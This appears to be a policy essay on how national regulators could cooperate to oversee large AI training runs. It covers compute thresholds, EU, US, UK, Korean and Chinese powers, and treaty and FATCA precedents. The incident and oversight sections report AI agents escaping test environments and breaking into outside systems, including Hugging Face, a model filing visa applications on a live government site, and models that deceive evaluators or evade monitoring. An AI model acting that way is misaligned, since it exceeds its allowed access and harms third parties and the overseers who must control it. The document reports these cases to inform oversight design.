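# How national AI regulators could cooperate to enforce rules on large-scale AI training

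## Large AI training and the limits of national rules

Cooperation between AI regulators means that public authorities in different countries share the work of overseeing companies that build advanced artificial intelligence. Governments have cooperated in this way on banks, airlines and medicines for decades, but such arrangements are new for AI. They are needed because developers build and sell the largest models across borders. A company with headquarters in one country may rent computers in two others and offer the finished product almost everywhere. The regulator of the headquarters country (the home regulator) can question the company's managers but has no right to enter a data centre abroad. A host regulator, in a country where the data centre stands or the model is on offer, can reach the building or the customers, but the company's decision-makers are elsewhere.

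Much of this oversight turns on the training run, the computation that produces an AI model from data.

### What a training run needs

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, software feeds the model examples and adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. The first stage, pre-training, uses the most computing and takes the model through billions or trillions of examples. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, estimates that this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model with narrower datasets and rewards for good answers. It takes less computing but a great deal of human labour,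 some of it under cross-border contracts.

The chips need buildings, cooling, electricity and engineers. The computing for one training run at the frontier, meaning at or near the highest level of capability of its time, costs about $500 million, and Bengio and colleagues cite projections of $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, considers a possible run in 2030 that uses ten thousand times the computation behind GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. It would draw about 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. Some developers own their data centres and others rent from cloud companies, so a foreign company may operate the machines.

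### Counting the compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, gives developers this formula for estimating it from hardware:

**compute = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds**

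Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that the run achieves. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), gives realistic values. The peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip is close to 10^15 operations per second in the usual 16-bit number format. Utilisation is usually between 20% and 60%, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and for earlier calculations to finish. Leading runs usually last two to four months. In July 2024, a cluster in Memphis belonging to the company xAI became the first to reach 100,000 H100s.

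Take 100,000 such chips at 40% utilisation for 90 days, which is 7,776,000 seconds:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

That is a plausible size for a current frontier run, since the largest have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to Bengio and colleagues. But the estimate depends heavily on utilization and training time. The same cluster would perform about 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP at 20% utilization over 60 days, and about 6.2 × 10^26 at 60% over 120 days. A supervisor who knows only how many chips a company has could misjudge the size of the run by a factor of six.

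A second way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of parameters (the weights in use) by the number of training tokens (the small pieces of text that the model reads) and then by six. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP this way, compared with 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation. However, developers tend to treat model design and training data as trade secrets, while a cloud company can often supply the hardware figures without seeing either.

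Deciding what counts as training compute causes more trouble than calculating it, because two regulators with different rules could put the same training run on opposite sides of a legal threshold. The European Commission includes fine-tuning and the generation of any synthetic training data that is not public, and accepts an error of 30%. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues for counting only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% and other firms repeat it many times on the same model. That figure predates the models that rely on heavy post-training, so the disagreement matters more now. The Commission's method also counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. Since 8-bit arithmetic roughly doubles a chip's peak speed, using it can about double the compute counted on the same hardware.

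### Why regulators start from compute, and where it misleads them

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties or extra scrutiny apply. EU law sets one at 10^25 FLOP. A major advantage of such a threshold is that developers can estimate compute before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. Heim and Koessler add that models trained with more compute have on average been more capable, and that a high threshold exempts small firms because they cannot afford that much compute. They want regulators to use the threshold as a first filter to identify models that need a closer look, and then to decide what the developer must do based on tests of the model itself.

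Compute is also physical. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, points out that large data centres are hard to hide and that their operations can be counted. A government can stop a shipment of chips, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset. Supply is also concentrated. TSMC alone makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Belfield compares the AI supply chain, where many steps have only one to three companies, with nuclear trade, where each sensitive item on the international control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. This mostly helps governments with chip companies on their soil, because they can withhold supply and other governments depend on their help.

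The compute count is a weaker guide to what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2024 study's estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of two to six each year. At that pace, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take between 2.8 × 10^24 and 2.5 × 10^25 in two years, and the lower figure is below the EU's threshold. The compute used in the largest training runs has also grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a threshold set at the compute of today's largest run would be about a twenty-fifth of the largest run's compute in two years.

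These trends push a threshold in opposite directions, and whether to lower or raise it depends on the regulator's purpose. A regulator worried about a specific ability, such as help with a biological weapon, has to lower the threshold as algorithms improve. A regulator who wants to watch only the leading developers has to raise it. Erben and colleagues favour the second use, with thresholds that cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models and regular reviews to maintain that scope. Countries that start with the same threshold but different purposes will end up with different thresholds.

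A training-compute threshold can also miss capabilities gained after pre-training. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these improvements can be worth 5 to 20 times the original training compute. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, gain further from extra computing during use, which the threshold does not count. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and the Commission leaves the stronger model's training out of the new model's total. The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that training compute is an “imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities”, according to a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

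Proxies have created loopholes in treaties before. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article on laws that rely on poorly chosen terms, describes how the 1967 Outer Space Treaty barred its parties from placing nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union then developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full circle, which the wording did not cover. The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree on a better ban until 1979. A compute threshold in an international agreement would invite similar workarounds, and amending it would require every party's consent.

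*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes regulating the firm, including its internal practices and every model it builds, instead of individual models. Ball notes that many thresholds missed the first reasoning models, although these were clearly at the frontier, and that developers now change their models almost weekly. Regulating the firm is probably the better approach for a regulator in the developer's home country. It is less useful to an authority in a country that hosts only a data centre, because that authority has no developer to supervise but can ask about the data centre's many chips. Compute is therefore likely to remain part of cross-border work even if national laws move towards regulating firms.

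### The 2026 incidents and the period before release

In July 2026 OpenAI said that its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped their testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, an online repository of AI software. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations during tests, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. The harm came from testing, without any customer misuse. Rules that apply only once a product is on the market do not cover this stage. The system a model breaks into may also be in any country, including one whose regulator does not know about the test.

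On 21 September the EU and 20 countries issued a joint declaration on frontier AI. They called for mandatory testing before deployment, independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks, and shared methods for reporting serious incidents. They also asked UN member states to explore an international institution that would set standards and enable verification, in which one party checks that another is keeping to agreed rules. The declaration is a pledge and gives no regulator a new power. The Straits Times noted that the United States and China did not join. Their regulators matter most because the two countries produced 64.5% and 24.2% of the world's notable AI models in 2024, by a count that Bengio and colleagues reproduce.

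### Four reasons to act across borders

International cooperation takes time and money, and not every AI problem needs it. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to tell which problems do, based on four things that give states a reason to act together: harm that crosses borders, firms that move to escape rules, unequal capacity among regulators, and incompatible rules.

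Harm from AI crosses borders because AI products are used internationally. A few models, mostly from the United States and China, underlie services in health care, finance and education around the world, and a fault in one model can affect every service built on it. Even a country with excellent rules for its own developers is exposed to harm from models developed elsewhere.

Training is easier to move to a country with laxer rules than the size of the data centres suggests, because a developer can rent computing capacity there without moving its staff or headquarters. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists this workaround among the weaknesses of checks based on the location of hardware. The scarcity of the best chips limits how much training can move this way. There is still little public evidence that developers have moved training abroad to avoid safety rules, and the concern that they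 will rests mostly on their incentive to do so.

Testing a frontier model takes specialists and computing power that some public institutions struggle to obtain. Most countries have no leading developer, so the frontier models used there will come from abroad. Unless another authority shares its findings, their regulators must rely on the company's own claims or run tests they may be unable to afford.

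Incompatible rules hurt both companies and regulators. *Position* (2026), which supports common technical protocols for AI governance, warns that the same system may be classed as low risk in one country and high risk in another, leading to duplicated assessments. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) identifies the lack of standard procedures for cross-border enforcement as one gap in present arrangements. It proposes common methods for sharing information, conducting joint investigations and collecting evidence, modelled on the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime.

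Dennis and colleagues applied their four tests to nine policy areas and found strong benefits from international action in five: oversight of compute providers, model evaluations, incident monitoring, risk management protocols and labelling content by origin. The benefits were lower or mixed for data privacy, the origin of training data, chip distribution and bias reduction. The case for cooperation is therefore strongest in the areas closest to the training run.

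### The case for domestic rules first

Many people who accept all four reasons would still start with national rules. Bengio and colleagues note that coordination constrains national sovereignty, can tie governments up in long negotiations, and reduces experiments with different rules while nobody knows which ones work. Cihon and Kemp, in *Fragmentation and the Future*, drew on the history of environmental, trade and security regimes and saw a risk that a central AI body would be slow and brittle. They also found that demanding rules deter countries from joining, so rules that everyone can accept tend to be weak. Ball goes further and wants several government-authorised private certifiers to try out rival approaches.

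These objections are strong arguments against a single world regulator or a uniform code, but weaker ones against cooperation among national regulators that keep their own laws, since a country can share incident reports with others and still experiment with its own rules. Waiting to cooperate also has a drawback, because laws drafted in isolation are harder to reconcile later.

Belfield proposes a sequence that combines much of both positions. National governments would first require developers to give notice of large runs, report on security and share test results, and an international agency would later harmonise and monitor those regimes. He admits that the plan depends on compute remaining scarce and decisive, and that better algorithms or training spread over many distant sites would weaken it. The order still seems right, because a regulator can share only the information that its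 own law allows it to collect, and can inspect on a foreign counterpart's behalf only where it has the power to inspect.

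## What existing AI supervisors can lawfully do

The public bodies that oversee AI developers have very unequal powers. This section calls them all supervisors, even those that cannot issue binding orders. The European Commission can demand a developer's documents, test its model and fine it, while the main American and British testing bodies can examine only what companies agree to show them. Most binding powers start when a model goes on the market, so the law covers training much less than the finished product.

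### The EU AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's 2024 AI Act against providers of general-purpose AI models. These models can perform a wide range of tasks, and other firms can build them into their own products. Every provider must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

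A second tier of duties applies to models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model is presumed to pose such risk once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The provider may dispute this, and the Commission may add models below that threshold. Providers in this tier must evaluate their models, reduce the risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. The risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control and cyber attacks, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

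Article 52 gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission after its model passes the threshold, or after it learns that the model will. The example cluster of 100,000 chips performs about 4 × 10^19 operations per second, so it reaches the threshold of 10^25 FLOP in just under three days. Even if the two weeks began only then, the provider would have to notify the Commission by day 17 of a 90-day run. The AI Office can therefore learn of a frontier run while it is under way, but it has no right to approve the run.

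The Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Article 91 lets the Office request documents and other information. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model under Article 92, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. The Act allows access for this evaluation through an interface or other technical means, including source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €20 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to €600 million, which is more than the computing for a current frontier training run costs.

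The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", but Article 101 of the AI Act lets the Commission fine a provider that fails to comply.

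*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by 24 November the Commission had put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents. It asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor. An open letter from The Future Society and other groups urged EU leaders to follow these requests with evaluations and, where needed, fines and removal from the market. The groups pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results. That seems to me the more urgent request, since the power to fine providers for false statements is little use if the authority cannot detect them.

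The detailed rules are also weaker than the Act itself. A code of practice explains how to assess systemic risk, but it binds only the companies that sign it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that only harmonised technical standards give a provider a legal presumption of compliance, and that none yet exists for these models.

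It is less clear how far the Office's powers reach before a model is released. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. However, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A developer that plans to sell in Europe has to prepare for the Act during training. The Commission has much less power over a developer that trains a model abroad and keeps it for internal use, even though the July incidents happened during testing.

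### Washington's voluntary arrangements

The United States has no federal law that licenses or supervises frontier training. Its main testing body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) before a presidential order of 29 September told agencies to replace “artificial intelligence” with “super intelligence”.

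CAISI tests models before and after release. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with reduced or no safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated earlier agreements, so every major American frontier developer was taking part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

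This access is generous, but NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the agreements as voluntary. In May the centre had no permanent legal standing, and bills to provide it had not passed. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. A foreign authority that signs an arrangement with the centre therefore cannot be sure how long the centre will keep its present role.

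The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed by leaders of six companies on 29 September, applies more directly to training. The companies promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended during training and deployment. They also promised internal monitoring teams, independent outside assessments and board committees to receive the audit reports, according to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026). President Trump called the accord “morally binding”, but PYMNTS reported that it carries no penalties and does not require companies to publish audit results. It may still have some legal effect in time. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by lawyers at Arnold & Porter, argues that such commitments can shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign.

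### The October demand for incident reports

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Days later the task force told developers that they must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy the harm. Anthropic had just revealed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form, which failed to load.

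The task force described disclosure as a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. Its statement specified no enforcement mechanism or penalty, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, and no public account names a statute behind the demand. The task force is to recommend improvements under existing authorities, as LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026) reported, and the renaming order puts no obligations on private companies. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting on 15 October, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Two days later, Clayton was still considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The demand is best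 understood as political pressure on companies that have strong reasons to stay on good terms with the White House. The task force's 120 days end in February 2027, and its recommendations could change this.

On 16 October NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and evaluation. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies ask companies to assess risks before a training run and to start or resume it only when company leaders are satisfied. This leaves the decision to the company rather than the government. The agencies also define a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. Hoefer notes that this includes incidents that affect no one outside the company.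 A binding reporting law could use this definition to cover training failures that never reach a customer.

Ordinary law still applies when a model causes harm. The Justice Department announced a task force on 5 November to coordinate civil and criminal enforcement involving AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Prosecutors can investigate a break-in after it happens, but that power does not let them routinely observe training.

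Congress could create a real regulator by passing a bill that Senators Schatz and Warner introduced in September. It would establish a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*), or about $91 million for a violation lasting a year. The White House has preferred to work privately with the companies. In August it met the largest developers about frontier-model rules that it was not making public (Nolan 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*), which makes it hard for foreign regulators to align their requirements with those rules.

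### State laws in the United States

California has gone further than the federal government. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The example cluster would exceed that threshold after about 29 days. The law requires developers to publish information about their models. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries matter for training because they cover models that a company has not released.

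California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The state Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, about 0.2% of the computing cost of a frontier training run. SB 53 gives no agency the power to approve, test or halt a run.

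California's SB 53 and the EU Act use different categories of harm, according to a comparison cited by Schwab and colleagues. SB 53's "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" have no direct EU counterparts, so the same event could be reportable under one law but not the other. Neither law requires companies to report near misses or provides a way to combine related incidents that are each too small to report.

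New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier models. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. State laws are an uncertain basis for cooperation with foreign regulators, because the White House wants Congress to override them. Its proposal had not become law as of July, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

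### The United Kingdom and South Korea

The UK AI Security Institute, which the government set up after the first AI safety summit in 2023, tests the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities and misuse. Schwab and colleagues report that in ten evaluation runs it recorded nineteen cases of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people. But the institute has no statutory powers, so it cannot demand access to a model, order a developer to fix one or impose a fine. Its access depends on developers and partly on the US government, which asked American companies not to share unreleased models with the institute and then reversed that request, according to Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*.

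South Korea's binding AI Framework Act took effect in January 2026. Under its Enforcement Decree, operators of AI systems that were trained with at least 10^26 FLOP and meet certain other criteria must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life. They must report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT, which can investigate suspected violations and order an operator to stop or correct them.

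The Korean ministry can impose an administrative fine of only up to 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and it has promised a grace period of at least a year before it starts fining companies. Schwab and colleagues also found that no jurisdiction in their sample outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Korean operators must assess risk, but the ministry cannot require the kind of model testing that the EU can.

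### China's rules on services and its guidance on training

China's binding rules depend mainly on whether a company offers an AI service to the public in mainland China. Technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that some security assessments and filings come before launch, while other duties continue afterwards. The *Interim Measures for Generative AI Services* also set duties for training data and annotation, and let regulators inspect training data and algorithms. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, can therefore look back at how a company trained the model behind a public service.

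But these rules do not cover a company that develops a model without offering it to the public. Releasing a model's weights for download may not count as providing a service either, according to Zhao. This is a large gap, because a developer cannot withdraw copies that others have already downloaded.

China's guidance on training is more ambitious than its binding rules. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, from a national standards committee, addresses models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments. It recommends that developers validate safety during training, but it gives independent evaluators no enforceable right to continuing access to a training run. A foreign government that treated the framework as a legal commitment would overestimate what Beijing can enforce through it.

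### Twenty middle powers

Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer of their own, counting the EU as one. Between June and July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and ministry websites, and outside experts checked the results. They recorded individual provisions in four areas: systemic risk assessment, evaluation and verification, prohibitions and the detection of breaches, and serious incident reporting. They also recorded where they had confirmed that no rule existed, so that readers would not mistake these cases for gaps in the research.

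One study found 101 relevant instruments, from statutes to national strategies. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas it examined, but only 22% of provisions were in binding law. Seventeen jurisdictions had at least one definition of general-purpose AI or a close equivalent. In fifteen of these, the rules cover a model if it matches a written description or produces a certain kind of content. Only the EU and South Korea add a quantitative trigger and a power to designate models.

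The EU and South Korea are the only places in the sample with binding, economy-wide duties on providers to assess systemic risk. Their compute thresholds differ by a factor of ten, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would be presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU but would fall below South Korea's threshold. Bills in Kenya, Chile, Brazil and Nigeria would make assessments mandatory, but none had passed when the search closed.

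Few existing rules apply early enough to affect training. Fewer than one in three provisions on systemic risk assessment apply before release, and none of those that have a public authority do the assessing is specific to that stage. Almost every evaluation body in the sample also lacks the power to act on what it finds. Many middle powers could therefore contribute testers or incident data to a joint effort, but few could enforce its conclusions against a developer.

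The team chose the mapping's sample deliberately, so the percentages do not describe the whole world. The mapping covers what the rules require, not how officials apply them, and leaves out defence and national security. Its framework drew partly on the EU Act, which helps to explain why the EU scores best. That bias matters less for the finding on triggers, since a numerical threshold is easy to recognise in a legal text.

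### Who could stop a training run today

The table shows the main supervisors as of December 2026. "Power over training" means a legal power that applies during a training run.

| Body | Legal basis | Trigger | Power over training itself | Penalty | Power to cooperate abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | AI Act | General-purpose model; extra duties presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Receives notice; no express power to halt a run | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | May exchange confidential information under suitable arrangements (Article 78) |
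| CAISSI, United States | Voluntary agreements; no permanent statute as of May 2026 | Developer's consent | None; can test unreleased models | None | Joint testing and research; cannot compel evidence for a partner |
| Super Intelligence Force, United States | Presidential task force; no statute cited for its reporting demand | An incident involving a model | None | None stated | No specific power announced |
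| California's Office of Emergency Services and Attorney General | SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Receives risk summaries on internal use; cannot halt a run | Up to $1 million per violation | No foreign route in SB 53 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government policy, no statutory powers | Developer's consent | None; can test unreleased models | None | Joint testing and research by agreement |
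| Ministry of Science and ICT, South Korea | AI Framework Act and Enforcement Decree | At least 10^26 FLOP and other criteria | Can order an operator to stop or correct a violation | Up to 30 million won | General support for international cooperation |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Interim Measures for Generative AI Services | Service to the public in mainland China | Can inspect training data and algorithms of covered services | Warnings, correction orders and suspension of the service | General support for international exchange |

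None of these bodies has an express power to halt a training run for being too large or too dangerous. South Korea's ministry comes closest on paper. If an operator trained a covered system without the required risk management, the ministry could order it to stop the violation, which might in practice mean pausing the training. That reading is untested, and a fine of about $20,000 would not deter a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a run.

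The EU has less direct authority over the training run but much more leverage. A developer that expects to earn billions in Europe may well change its training plans if the Commission is likely to restrict the finished model. The threat is weaker against a company that does not need the European market or that plans to use the model only internally. China's government probably has the most practical influence over its own developers. A foreign partner cannot rely on that influence, however, because it comes from the state's wider power over companies rather than from its published AI rules.

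In the United States, where a stop order would matter most, no federal AI supervisor can issue one. A court might order a company to stop unlawful conduct, but someone would first have to show that the training broke an existing law. If a foreign regulator asked the United States to stop a dangerous run, American officials could ask the developer to pause and offer to test the model. To require either, they would need a new law or a novel use of an existing one.

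## How a government can commit itself to cooperate

A government that wants to help a foreign supervisor has to decide how firmly to promise that help. Ministers can sign a declaration in an afternoon, while a treaty may take years to negotiate and ratify. A firm promise is harder for the next government to drop, but fewer governments will make one for that reason.

### Five forms of commitment

The table lists the forms from weakest to strongest. "Executive agreement" is an American term for an international agreement that the president makes without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs. International law treats the two alike, so the difference matters mainly inside the United States.

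| Form | Who can make it | Does it bind successors? | How it ends | What follows from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint declaration | Leaders or ministers | No | Governments disown it or stop acting on it | Criticism |
| Memorandum of understanding (MoU) | Heads of regulators, within their existing powers | Usually not in law | Written notice, often short | The partner may stop helping |
| Domestic statute | The legislature | Yes, until a legislature changes it | Repeal, amendment or an expiry date | Domestic courts can enforce any duty in it |
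| Executive agreement | The US president, sometimes with authority from Congress | Yes, until a government withdraws | Notice under its terms | The partner may suspend its own duties or seek redress |
| Treaty | The executive signs and the legislature usually approves | Yes, until a government withdraws | Notice under its terms | As above, plus a court or arbitration if the parties agreed to one |

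Governments can issue declarations quickly because they don't have to change any laws. In the Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*, two ministers announced their intent to deepen collaboration between their countries' AI safety institutes. Both have since left those posts, and a statement of intent does not oblige their successors to continue. Signing a declaration is also a poor predictor of what a government will do. China signed the declaration of the February 2025 Paris summit, the Prime Minister's Office's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. Yet the British institute tests frontier models with developers' consent, and China's signature gave foreign regulators no access to Chinese frontier models.

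An MoU is more practical, since regulators can use it to name contact points and agree on how to make requests. It cannot give either regulator a new power or override a secrecy law that forbids officials to pass on a developer's documents. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) memorandum works because securities regulators must have the relevant powers under their own law before they join.

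A country can supply those powers by statute without waiting for anyone else. How useful the statute is to a foreign partner depends on whether it requires officials to help or only permits them to. Under American securities law, the Securities and Exchange Commission "may" investigate on behalf of a foreign counterpart, even where the conduct would be lawful in the United States, but the foreign regulator cannot insist. Article 78 of the EU's AI Act is permissive in the same way. A statute that used "shall" instead of "may" would give officials a duty that a court could enforce, although a foreign regulator might still lack the standing to sue.

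Executive agreements bind the United States internationally, but a president acting alone generally cannot use one to override a statute or create powers that Congress has withheld. For example, a president could promise a foreign government test results that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre already holds, if the centre's agreements with developers allow it, but not documents that no American law lets officials demand.

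Treaties last longer, but they are easier to leave than to join. The United States gave six months' notice in December 2001 and left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in June 2002 without a Senate vote. In countries such as the United Kingdom and Canada, a treaty has no effect in domestic law until parliament legislates. Even a signed agreement may not yet be in force. In June 2026, Canada and France announced an agreement on exchanging classified information, including information on AI, but the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Carney deepens partnership with France* (2026) describes its effects as beginning "once in force".

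These forms work best together. A treaty or executive agreement sets out governments' obligations to each other, a statute gives officials the legal power to meet them, and an MoU covers day-to-day work. For most countries, the statute is the best place to start because the other two depend on it.

### Commitments that wait for a condition

A government that is willing to act only if others do, or only if the danger grows, can make a conditional commitment. It accepts the commitment now, but the commitment takes effect only once the condition is met. Outsiders must be able to check the condition, and somebody must have the authority to declare that it has been met.

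The most common condition is that enough other states join. The 2015 Paris climate agreement needed 55 parties that together produced 55% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, and it took effect within eleven months of its adoption. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 instead needs ratification by 44 named states, so any one of them can block it. It has still not entered into force because several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

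The choice of percentage matters just as much in AI, where two countries produce most of the notable models. In the 2024 count, 64.5% of these models were American and 24.2% were Chinese. On those figures, an agreement that required states with half of the total could not start without the United States. A 30% condition would let it start without the United States, but only if China and several others joined. With a 10% condition, countries other than the United States and China could begin alone, but they would have little authority over the leading developers.

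A government could also make its commitment conditional on the creation of a foreign regulator. The United States has no federal AI regulator today, but another country's parliament could pass a law now that requires its own regulator to assist an American one once Congress creates it. The American CLOUD Act of 2018 similarly sets a condition for cooperation, allowing agreements on electronic evidence only with countries whose legal safeguards the Attorney General has certified. Congress then has 180 days to object, and the Attorney General must renew the certification every five years. A conditional law for AI would let supporters of an American regulator show Congress that foreign help would begin on the day the regulator started work.

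A third kind of commitment takes effect when a danger threshold is crossed, for example when a model can carry out a serious cyber attack without human help. It appeals to governments that think strict controls are premature, but it is hard to write. Developers hold most of the evidence, and the country where the model was trained has reasons to dispute a finding that the threshold has been crossed. A compute threshold would be easier to check than a capability threshold. Governments also have to agree on the response in advance. Under the International Health Regulations, the head of the World Health Organization decides whether an outbreak is an international emergency, after consulting an expert committee. The recommendations that follow do not bind governments, so even a clear trigger leads to uneven action.

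A drawback of conditional commitments is that a government can sign one to get credit for cooperating, knowing that the condition is unlikely to be met. An expiry date, or a smaller duty that starts at once, would make it harder to use the commitment as an excuse for delay.

### How foreign governments came to collect data for the American tax authority

The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act, or FATCA, is the clearest case of governments changing their own laws to serve an American agency. Congress passed it in 2010 to find Americans who hid money in foreign banks. The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, but its tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), could not order a bank in Zurich or Toronto to hand over records. Congress did have power over the money those banks earned in the United States. If a foreign bank does not report its American customers, whoever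 pays it interest, dividends or similar income from American sources must withhold 30% of the payment.

The 30% is withheld from the whole payment, not just the profit. Suppose a bank earns $100 million in American interest and pays $90 million to fund the investments behind it. It would normally make $10 million, but withholding would take $30 million and leave it with a $20 million loss. Few international banks could absorb such losses or afford to leave American markets.

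Many of the banks could not lawfully comply either, because secrecy and data protection laws at home barred them from sending customer records to a foreign tax authority. This gave their governments a strong reason to negotiate. The US Treasury worked out a solution with France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom, and in 2012 it published two model agreements.

Under Model 1, a bank searches its accounts for signs of an American owner, such as a birthplace or address in the United States. It gives its own country's tax authority the customer's name, address, American taxpayer number, account number, balance and income. The authority sends these records to the IRS through an encrypted system within nine months of the end of the year. The IRS can compare them with what the taxpayer declared.

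Under Model 2, which Japan and Switzerland chose, the partner government allows and instructs its banks to report directly to the IRS. For existing customers who do not consent, the bank reports only the number of accounts and their combined value. The IRS can then ask the partner government for the details. Switzerland signed a new agreement in 2024 to move to Model 1.

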